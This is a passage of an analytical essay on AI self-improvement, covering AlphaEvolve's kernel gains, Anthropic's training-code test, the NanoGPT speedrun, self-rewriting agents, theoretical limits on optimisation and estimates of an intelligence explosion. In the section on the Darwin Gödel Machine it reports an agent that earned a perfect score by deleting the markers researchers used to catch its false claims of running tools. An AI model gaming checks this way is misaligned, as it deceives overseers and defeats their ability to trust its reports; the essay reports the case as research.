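The case closest to self-improvement involves a kernel used in Gemini's own training. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, in this case matrix multiplication. Like Leiserson's tuned program, this kernel cuts large matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after, so engineers had either run a new search for each shape or written a rule by hand.

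AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule and timed it on real chips. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, let AlphaEvolve optimise the rule for half of them, and tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law shows how much of the training time the kernel took. If its speed rose by a factor of 1.23, it took 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. To save 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have accounted for a fraction

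*f* = 0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053

or about 5% of training time. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in the kernel's running time. If he meant that running time fell by 23%, the fraction is 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%. The 1% is also a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

An infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%. Matrix multiplication does nearly all the arithmetic in a language model, so the figure is probably this low because Gemini's training uses many different pieces of code for matrix multiplication and AlphaEvolve tuned just one of them. Tuning the others as well could cut training time by more than 1% in total, provided each has as much room for improvement as the first did.

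Even a 1% cut in training time can save much more computation than the search uses. If a training run takes 3 million chip-hours, a 1% cut saves 30,000. Testing 5,000 candidates for ten minutes each on one chip takes about 830 chip-hours. The language models that write the candidates also need computation, but the same rule can keep saving time in later runs.

AlphaEvolve saved proportionally much more of engineers' time than of computation. Novikov and colleagues write that it reduced the work of optimising the kernel from several months to days, while the announcement says weeks to days. The resulting saving in computation was 1%.

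AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a memory-saving way of comparing tokens, in a model that Google runs at large scale. The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues don't report the effect on the whole model. They called the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and said a gain takes months to feed into the next version.

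Where people had tuned the existing rules for longer, AlphaEvolve sometimes gained nothing. Slides from the compiler project LLVM (2025) give two examples. The first is inlining, where a compiler replaces a call to a routine with a copy of its code. AlphaEvolve's search started with a rule that made performance 33% worse and finished 0.2% below the baseline, about level with the handwritten rules. The second is choosing which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage slots. For Google Search, the new rule improved from 0.55% to 0.15% below the baseline. It was much simpler than the handwritten rules it matched, which helps programmers but doesn't save computation. In a newer area, rewriting the operations in AI programs, early results were 7% better than handwritten rules, based partly on a model's performance estimates.

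### AlphaEvolve a year later

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that Google's engineers now use the system as a standard tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage for each request.

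Some of the largest gains were at other companies. The payments firm Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its models of atomic forces train and run about four times as fast. Google DeepMind was presenting its best examples, and the update doesn't describe the code these firms started with. The most likely reason they gained more than Gemini's team is that fewer specialists had already worked on their code.

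The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so 1% remains the only published figure for how much AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of its own models.

### Anthropic's training-code task

A much larger number comes from a test that Anthropic gives to each new Claude model. Claude receives a program that trains a small language model using only ordinary processors, according to Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting the time from 60 minutes to 20 gives a score of 3.

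Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much Claude models sped up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup was about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models became much better at this kind of work, because the task stayed the same. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. A skilled person reaches a score of 4 in a working day, but might get much further in a month. Claude can also try, time and discard far more versions than a person can in the same time, and this speed may account for much of its lead on a task that rewards it.

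Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a real training speed-up, because the number depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Cunningham and colleagues are also concerned that AI systems might improve quickly at the kind of optimisation such tests measure but more slowly at some other kinds of algorithmic research, which would then limit progress.

### A public race to train a small model

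Outsiders can check the evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, because each record comes with its code. Contestants race to train a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. They all use the same hardware, one machine with eight H100 chips.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) traces the record training time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes in May 2025, a more than 15-fold speedup in 11 months. The 20 steps from the first record to the 21st each made training about 1.15 times faster on average. Some steps improved how the model learns, and others improved how well the program used the chips. One record came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the program is built on.

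Most of the techniques suit a small model and a short run, but some have proved useful elsewhere. Muon, a new method of adjusting parameters during training, came out of the contest, and other researchers have since shown that it helps much larger language models. A large company wouldn't get the full 15-fold gain, because its code already included many of the improvements that the first contestants had to add.

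Zhao and colleagues turned the records into a test of AI agents, language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. In each of 19 tasks, an agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It may also get hints, which range from an outline of the changed code to a short paper explaining the idea. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

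share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the next record is 8 and the agent reaches 9, the agent has recovered half of the improvement. An agent that makes the program slower gets a negative score.

The agents struggled to match the next record even with detailed hints. They used language models from early 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. Later models would also be harder to test fairly, because the winning code is public and may be in their training data. The results do show that the tested models needed more than a description of an improvement to make it work, which is a problem for the simplest kind of self-improvement, where an AI reads about a better algorithm and switches to it.

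By 2026 agents were finding improvements in similar programs on their own. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to tune nanochat, his project for training small language models, for about two days. It found around 20 changes that lowered the loss of a model with 12 layers. Karpathy then tested them on a model with 24 layers, where they all still helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speed-up of 1.12 times on code that an expert had already worked on. Karpathy reported that the gains added up, unlike those in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The larger model had only twice as many layers, so the result is only weak evidence of how the changes would work in a model thousands of times larger.

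### From 52-fold to 1%

The starting code explains much of the gap between Claude's result and AlphaEvolve's. If Claude's final version does the same arithmetic as the original, the original used at most 1/52, or about 2%, of the machine's capacity. Large training runs already use around 40% of their chips' peak, so their code could not run 52 times faster without changing the amount or precision of the arithmetic.

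The overall speedup also depends on how much of the program the AI can change. Claude could change the whole training program, while the kernel AlphaEvolve improved took about 5% of Gemini's training time. Making that kernel 52 times as fast would have made the whole run only 1.06 times as fast.

| What changed | Starting point | Speed-up | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training program, Claude Mythos Preview | Test code with much room for improvement | 52 | Anthropic |
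| NanoGPT contest, 21 records by its contestants | Public training code | more than 15 | Contestants; Zhao and colleagues reran the code |
| Klarna's transformer, AlphaEvolve | Company's own code | 2 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve | Rule designed by experts | 1.23 | Google DeepMind |
| nanochat, Karpathy's agent | Code already developed by an expert | 1.12 | Karpathy |
| Whole of Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve | Code tuned by a large team | 1.01 | Google DeepMind |
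| Compiler inlining, AlphaEvolve | Long-established handwritten rules | about 1 | LLVM |

The table's order doesn't come from a controlled comparison, because the AI systems differed in ability. AlphaEvolve's Gemini results used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview might find larger gains in the Gemini kernel. But even a perfect optimiser could not have gained much from that kernel alone, so the 1% gain reflects the limits of the target more than the ability of AlphaEvolve. An AI whose most heavily used code is already this well tuned would have to look for large gains in methods that need less arithmetic.

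### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions, runs the model's commands and selects its next input. The scaffold may be only a few thousand lines long, so an agent that can edit software can edit its own scaffold.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so the Darwin version uses tests instead. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one, which analyses its failures on a set of programming tasks and proposes a change to its own code. The changed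 agent then attempts the tasks and joins the archive if it still works.

The agents' share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. They gave themselves better tools for editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Producing several solutions improves results by using more computation on each task, so the rise isn't a gain in efficiency.

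The language model, the tasks and the procedure for choosing which agent to change next all stayed the same. The model's weights account for most of the system's ability and nearly all of its computation, and rewriting the scaffold can't improve them. Ordinary progress in models brought a larger gain on the same benchmark. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years.

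Tests are also easier to fool than proofs. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these claims.

Later systems have changed more of what the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, chooses which agent to develop by how well its descendants have done, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to whether its descendants would improve. In March 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said its M2.7 model took part in its own development by updating its memory, building tools for training experiments and revising its scaffold after seeing the results. This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the engineers'.

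A system could also change the model itself. Novikov and colleagues mention an approach that keeps training the language model during the search, and they suggest teaching future versions of Gemini to produce directly what AlphaEvolve now finds by searching. The computation used for search would then give the model a lasting ability, but each round would require more training, which takes much longer than editing a few thousand lines of code.

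### Research without a ready-made score

Making a given program faster is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide which questions to study and whether a result means anything, and no evaluator can score those decisions automatically.

Anthropic's strongest result falls between the two. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much the agents could close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, say, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70%.

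Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Small experiments on training methods are hard to rely on for the same reason.

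Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

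The improvement between models is probably real, but neither percentage compares Claude with a typical researcher. Anthropic chose the first group because the human decision was poor and the second because it was good. A Claude model judging another Claude model could also favour suggestions written in a familiar way.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. The company thinks people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without this judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it.

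### The effect on a whole company's pace

Companies that build AI systems should be able to see whether those systems are already making AI development much faster. Anthropic has published several signs of large gains. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code rather than what they achieve.

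In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace due to AI. This finding is also self-reported, but a company that sells AI has little reason to understate its product's effect.

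The two results can both be right. By Amdahl's law, making part of the work four times faster doubles the overall pace only if that part originally took two-thirds of the time. If AI speeds up half of the work fourfold, the whole becomes 1.6 times faster. Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and that wait depends on how many chips the company has. Anthropic has found that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so part of the time saved is lost waiting for human review.

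## How much room may be left and what it would buy

In the thread under *Why AI may not foom*, one commenter argued that software can't keep improving because efficiency has a maximum. For any given task and machine, the commenter wrote, one program performs best, and that program is 100% efficient. A program at 25% can double its efficiency twice and then has nothing left to gain. In general,

number of doublings left = log₂(1 / efficiency)

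The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the starting figure. A program at 25% has two doublings left, one at 0.1% has ten, and one at a millionth has twenty. The commenter gave no evidence that an AGI's programs would start near 25%.

The starting figure also depends on what counts as the task. Large training runs use about 40% of their chips' peak speed, so if the task is to do exactly the same arithmetic, an AI can gain at most a factor of 2.5. If the task is to train a model of any design to the same level of ability, the AI can also change the arithmetic. The limit is then higher, but nobody has calculated it.

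### Lower bounds

For some problems, mathematicians can prove a lower bound on the number of steps any algorithm needs. The standard example is sorting by comparing pairs of items. Three names have six possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and some lists need a third comparison. A list of *n* names has *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n* possible orders, so in the worst case a program needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons.

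Any method that sorts a million names by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, an old method that sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, takes at most 18.95 million, so no later method of this kind can cut that worst case by more than 2.4%.

The bound applies only to methods that compare items. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that programs usually sort numbers or text, which allows faster methods such as radix sort. To sort a million six-digit numbers, radix sort drops them into ten bins by their last digit, collects them in order, and repeats this for each of the other five digits. That takes six million placements and no comparisons. An AI could therefore do better than the bound by noticing that its data suit a different kind of method.

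Most of the textbook algorithms that Liu surveyed are already within a constant factor of their lower bounds, but harder problems seldom have useful lower bounds. Most computer scientists believe that Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has even proved that it takes more than *n*² steps. A task such as writing a good research paper lacks the exact definition that a proof would need.

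### Why no method always finds the best program

The same commenter stated, without proof, that finding the most efficient program is uncomputable in general, meaning that no single program can do it for every task.

A perfect optimiser, which would always return the best program for a task, can't exist. For any program P, consider the task of reading a number *k* and answering 1 if P stops within *k* steps and 0 if it doesn't. If P never stops, the answer is always 0, and the best program prints 0 without reading *k*. If P does stop eventually, the answer depends on *k*, so every correct program has to read it. Someone with a perfect optimiser could therefore find out whether P ever stops by giving it this task, running the resulting program once and checking whether it read *k*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

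The proof rules out a method that works on every program, but people and AI systems can still improve particular programs, and sometimes prove that one is nearly optimal. The proof therefore gives the commenter's objection little support. An AI might often be unable to tell how far its programs were from the limit, but this wouldn't reduce the distance.

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some tasks with inputs of unlimited size have no best program. In his speed-up theorem, he constructed a task for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one. The faster program could, for example, take only the square root of the number of steps, so that a million steps become a thousand. It can then be replaced by a program that is faster still, and so on without end.

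But Blum's theorem doesn't imply that an AI could gain speed endlessly. Each new program is faster than the last only on inputs above some size, and that size can keep growing from one program to the next. For inputs up to any fixed size, a fastest program exists, because the number of steps is a whole number and can't fall forever. Blum also designed the task purely for the proof, and no general procedure can find the faster programs.

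Leonid Levin published a result in 1973 that sounds even more useful. His universal search works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever each one produces. A program that is ℓ bits long gets about 1/2^ℓ of the running time. If the best program is ℓ bits long and takes *t* steps, including the check, then

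steps for universal search ≈ 2^ℓ × *t*

The length ℓ stays the same as the problem grows, so universal search is already as fast as the best program anyone could write, apart from a constant factor. But that constant is enormous. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length of just 125 characters of text, it is 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹. The record methods for matrix multiplication are impractical for a similar reason.

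AlphaEvolve searches among programs too, but its language models propose ones that are likely to work. If one proposal in 10,000 is an improvement, it needs about 10,000 attempts to find one. The amount of available room for improvement that an AI can use therefore depends heavily on how good its proposals are.

### An estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

None of these theorems gives a figure for training AI models. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate one by comparing AI training with human learning. Their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine a company whose AI systems have taken over all its AI research, and estimate that its software could then improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. This range is the sum of two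 gaps.

The smaller gap is between AI training and human learning. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this implies that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Forethought assumes that the company trained its AI with 10²⁸ operations, and that the AI needs about as much computation as a human brain to do an expert's work. Training would then have taken 10,000 times as much computation as human learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty.

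The larger gap is between human learning and the best learning possible. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on how people learn and guesses a factor for each:

| Possible improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10 |
| Better-quality data | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
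| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better coordination than people manage through language | 3–10 |

The lower figures multiply to about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, and the higher ones to about 10¹⁴. Because some of the improvements may overlap, Forethought reduced the upper end from fourteen orders to ten. Adding the two gaps gives 6 orders of magnitude at the low end (2 + 4) and 16 at the high end (6 + 10). In a version that starts before AI has automated the research, the range is 9 to 19.

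### Which inputs are measurements

Very few of these inputs are measurements. The figure of 10²⁴ depends on which of the brain's activities count as computation. A user in the LessWrong thread suggested that simulating a brain might take 10²² operations a second or more, partly because cells other than neurons may contribute to intelligence. Over a billion seconds, that would be 10³¹ operations, a thousand times more than the AI's assumed training run, and the gap between AI training and human learning would disappear. But 10³¹ is likely too high, because simulating every relevant cell is probably much harder than matching what the brain learns. The figure of 10²⁸ is an assumption about a future system, and the gap changes in proportion to it.

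The largest factor in the table, for more data, comes from applying a measured relationship far outside its tested range. The Chinchilla research found that a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assumes that a person takes in one data point a second, or about 10⁹ in thirty years. The brain would then have 100,000 synapses per data point, which is far too little data by the Chinchilla rule.

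The Chinchilla formula for loss gives such a brain an avoidable loss of about 1.25, nearly all of it from lack of data. By the same formula, a model with about 250 million parameters could reach that loss with 8 billion tokens of text, using about 50,000 times (4.7 orders of magnitude) less computation than the brain. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated a similar figure of 4.5 orders of magnitude for Forethought.

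Taken literally, this means a language model much smaller than the full-size GPT-2 could learn as much as an adult human. No model of that size comes close, so the brain must learn far more from each data point than the formula allows. The result also depends on what counts as a data point. If sight and hearing supply a thousand a second, the gain falls from 50,000-fold to about 200-fold. Forethought accepts that the best balance for a brain might be completely different from Chinchilla's. The other six factors multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude.

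Those six are guesses, each with a minimum of 3. Multiplying the six minimums gives 729, so nearly three of the four orders of magnitude at the low end come from assuming that every idea on the list gives at least a threefold gain. Overlap between the ideas could easily reduce this, as it did when Gundlach and colleagues tested several transformer improvements together. Forethought allowed for overlap at the high end of its range but not at the low end.

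Forethought also applies the estimate only to getting more capability from the same training run, not to getting the same capability from a smaller one. Cutting a training run of 10²⁸ operations by sixteen orders of magnitude would leave 10¹², which an H100 chip can do in about a thousandth of a second, and nobody expects to train an expert researcher that quickly. Even a cut of six orders would leave 10²² operations, about the size of a typical notable training run in 2023.

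Gains this large would also be unprecedented in AI training. The largest past example that Forethought cites is a 100-fold improvement, over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

### Objections to the brain comparison

The 10²⁴ operations cover only one person's lifetime. A baby's brain starts with a structure and learning rules that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while an AI model usually starts training from random numbers. A fair comparison might therefore count some of evolution's work on the human side.

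A partial reply is that evolution can't have passed on much knowledge directly. Forethought estimates that the genome limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), far fewer than the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Evolution mostly passed on a good way to learn, and an AI company that found an equally good one could use it in every later training run. This supports the claim that an efficient method exists, but it doesn't make the method easy to find, since universal search would never reach a program a billion bits long.

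People also learn from far less text than language models do, but learning from less data doesn't always take less computation. By Forethought's figures, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations for each data point. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does about 6 × 10¹² operations per token during training. Matching the brain's data efficiency might therefore save little computation. Forethought expects AI systems to select and produce better data, but acknowledges that this might take a lot of computation, which would offset part of the saving from training on it.

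The brain is also only one example of an efficient learner. One user in the LessWrong thread saw little evidence that people are near the maximum possible intelligence, partly because evolution worked under constraints unrelated to thinking, such as the need for a baby's skull to fit through its mother's pelvis. Another replied that human intelligence could be at 90% of the maximum or at 1%, and nobody can tell which. Even so, it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum. Forethought lists further constraints on the brain, whose signals travel slowly and whose synapses can respond only to nearby activity.

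Chips have their own constraints, however, especially in moving data to and from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and learning rules together, whereas an AI looking for better algorithms has to use the chips it already has. The brain's method might run much less efficiently on those chips.

The comparison makes a gap of a few orders of magnitude plausible, because human brains learn to do research and probably use less computation than such a training run would. It gives much weaker support to a gap of ten or more orders of magnitude, because that estimate depends on multiplying guesses about learners that don't exist.

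### What a gain buys on hard problems

Even a large gain may let an AI solve only slightly larger problems. If the cost of solving a problem doubles with each added element, a gain by a factor of *G* allows

extra elements = log₂ *G*

A 1,000-fold gain therefore adds about ten elements. The table starts with a computer that can just manage a problem with 100 elements:

| How the cost grows | Largest problem after a 1,000-fold gain | After a millionfold gain |
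|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 100,000 | 100 million |
| *n*² | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^*n* | 110 | 120 |

The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden rise in machine intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him noting that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard. If each added element doubles the computation a problem needs, a trillionfold gain in computing power makes room for only 40 more elements.

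*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the steepest growth rates usually apply to finding exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. An AI that accepts approximate answers like this can handle far larger problems than the 2^*n* row suggests.

An AI may not need to solve larger problems. Maxwell pointed out in the thread that a computer that runs twice as fast still solves the same problem in half the time, however steeply the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. With a 1,000-fold gain, a delivery firm that plans a thousand ordinary routes each morning would finish 1,000 times faster, though the same gain would barely help a mathematician who wants the exact answer to one enormous problem.

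Small advantages can also have large effects in competition. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of the chess engine Komodo, which was rated 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Looking further ahead in chess gets harder very quickly, but Komodo only has to look further than Carlsen does.

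### From efficiency to AI capability

For AI models, researchers can estimate what extra computation buys from test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many tests on one scale, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed for comparing models across benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training computation grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72. If better algorithms are worth as much as the extra computation they replace, then

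points gained = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

Multiplying effective compute by ten adds 6.5 × 2.303, or about 15 points, whatever the starting size. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year from larger training runs and better software combined, so 15 points is about a year of progress at that pace. Claude models provide a rough check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By the formula, that corresponds to a roughly twelvefold increase in effective compute.

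The table applies the formula to gains of different sizes, assuming that a company uses all the computation it saves to train a better model:

| Gain in efficiency | Factor | Index points | Time at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time | 1.01 | 0.07 | 1.6 days |
| Raising chip utilisation from 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 6 | 5 months |
| One order of magnitude | 10 | 15 | 1 year |
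| The LessWrong commenter's thousandfold gain | 1,000 | 45 | 3 years |
| Low end of Forethought's range | 10⁶ | 90 | 6 years |
| High end of Forethought's range | 10¹⁶ | 240 | 16 years |

GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 are about three years apart, so a thousandfold gain in training efficiency might bring an improvement similar to the one between those models. The gain would have to apply to all of training, whereas the plasma graph behind the commenter's figure covers one kind of simulation.

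The bottom rows are much less reliable than the top ones. Nobody has tested a model with effective compute anywhere near sixteen orders of magnitude beyond today's, so the 240-point figure comes only from extending a straight line. The slope may also be too steep. Larger models tend to be newer, so some of the 6.5 points may come from better algorithms and data rather than more computation. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the conversion fails if algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest they do. A company that improved its algorithms without buying more chips might then gain fewer than 15 points from what looked like a tenfold improvement.

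### What tenfold means for a workforce

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an openly speculative post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to describe in human terms what a better model could do, which index points don't show. For AI systems that already match top professionals, it suggests that a company could use a tenfold increase in effective compute to get three things at once: three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. That improvement in rank is like moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer in the world to the 50th-best.

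Dividing the gain this way makes sense because copies, speed and ability aren't interchangeable. A user in the LessWrong thread said that making a chicken's brain 10,000 times faster wouldn't produce a superhuman intelligence. Another argued that one clever person with 100 days would outperform 100 clever people with one day on most tasks, because few tasks divide neatly.

Redwood Research also puts the improvement in ability at about 1.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's abilities vary around the average. Part of the evidence comes from exams. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test, 0.5 higher on the SAT and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. In programming contests, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about one standard deviation, and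 OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1.

Exams and contests are narrow tests, and developers train models heavily for them, so ability at research might improve more slowly. Other comparisons, such as one based on human brain size, suggest faster improvement. A brain 12% larger than average (one standard deviation) goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in size is about twenty such steps, which would add six standard deviations of IQ. That calculation assumes that brain size causes the whole difference and that the pattern continues far beyond any human brain. Redwood Research gives it some weight, but relies more on the record of AI models.

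The two measures of ability diverge for larger gains. With a millionfold increase, Redwood Research imagines a company going from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. By the rank measure, each copy would be about as good as the best person in a trillion. By the standard-deviation measure, each copy would be 11 standard deviations above the median professional, a level that about one person in 5 × 10²⁷ would reach if ability were normally distributed. Redwood prefers standard deviations for systems beyond the human range, because the best Go programs are already better than rank would predict.

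The value of such ability depends on the work. The best AI researchers accomplish far more than typical ones, so Redwood Research expects further improvement to be useful there for a while, though returns might fall sharply at a level not far above the best humans. An ordinary adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so extra computation would not help.

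## Whether each gain makes the next one easier

A company can use better AI systems to look for the next improvement in its algorithms. Better systems do more research, but the easiest improvements are usually found first, so the remaining ones take more work to find. Progress speeds up if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky thought that whether it followed depended on the size of the returns, and he explained why using the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942.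 A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of neutrons in the Chicago reactor doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky set out an argument for each possibility. If *w* units of work on self-improvement bring a gain of only log *w*, the process stops almost at once. In base 2, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 9.97, and reinvesting that gain raises it only to 9.98. The world economy suggests a *k* just above 1, because it has grown roughly exponentially while people kept reinvesting what they invented. Human evolution suggests a higher *k*. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become much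 harder to find. An AI could also reinvest its discoveries in faster or larger "brains", which people have never been able to do.

In *Why AI may not foom*, John Maxwell questioned the evolutionary argument. Human brains improved partly through more neurons, more connections and more calories from cooked food, and such gains may multiply one another. An AI on fixed hardware can improve only its software, so the history of the brain is weak evidence about how quickly software improvements get harder.

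### Doublings that take more work

Maxwell's own model is simpler. He described each possible improvement by the factor by which it multiplies performance and the work it takes, and assumed that an AI would start with those that offer the largest gains for the work involved. He then grouped the improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. Seven improvements of 10% nearly make up a tier, since 1.1⁷ = 1.95. If each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, an AI that has just become twice as productive finishes it in the same time as the last, and growth is exponential. Growth slows if the work more than doubles from tier to tier, and accelerates if it less than doubles.

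Maxwell also estimated how long a doubling would take. He supposed that an AGI arrived in 2080, after 80 years of AI research, and then did as much research each year as the whole human field. One more year would add 1/80 to the total, so a doubling would take more than 50 years. But this assumes that every year of research improves software by the same amount. A common estimate is that the training efficiency of language models grows threefold a year. By that measure, human researchers have been doubling the quality of language model software in under eight months.

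Recent models sum up the tiers in one number. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson assume that AI systems do all AI research and the hardware stays fixed, so each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

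Their example starts with one AI researcher, who writes a paper a month and needs two papers to double efficiency. Each doubling also doubles the number of researchers, from one to two to four. If the second and third doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months.

In general, efficiency doubles when cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. Twice as many researchers share the work, which gives

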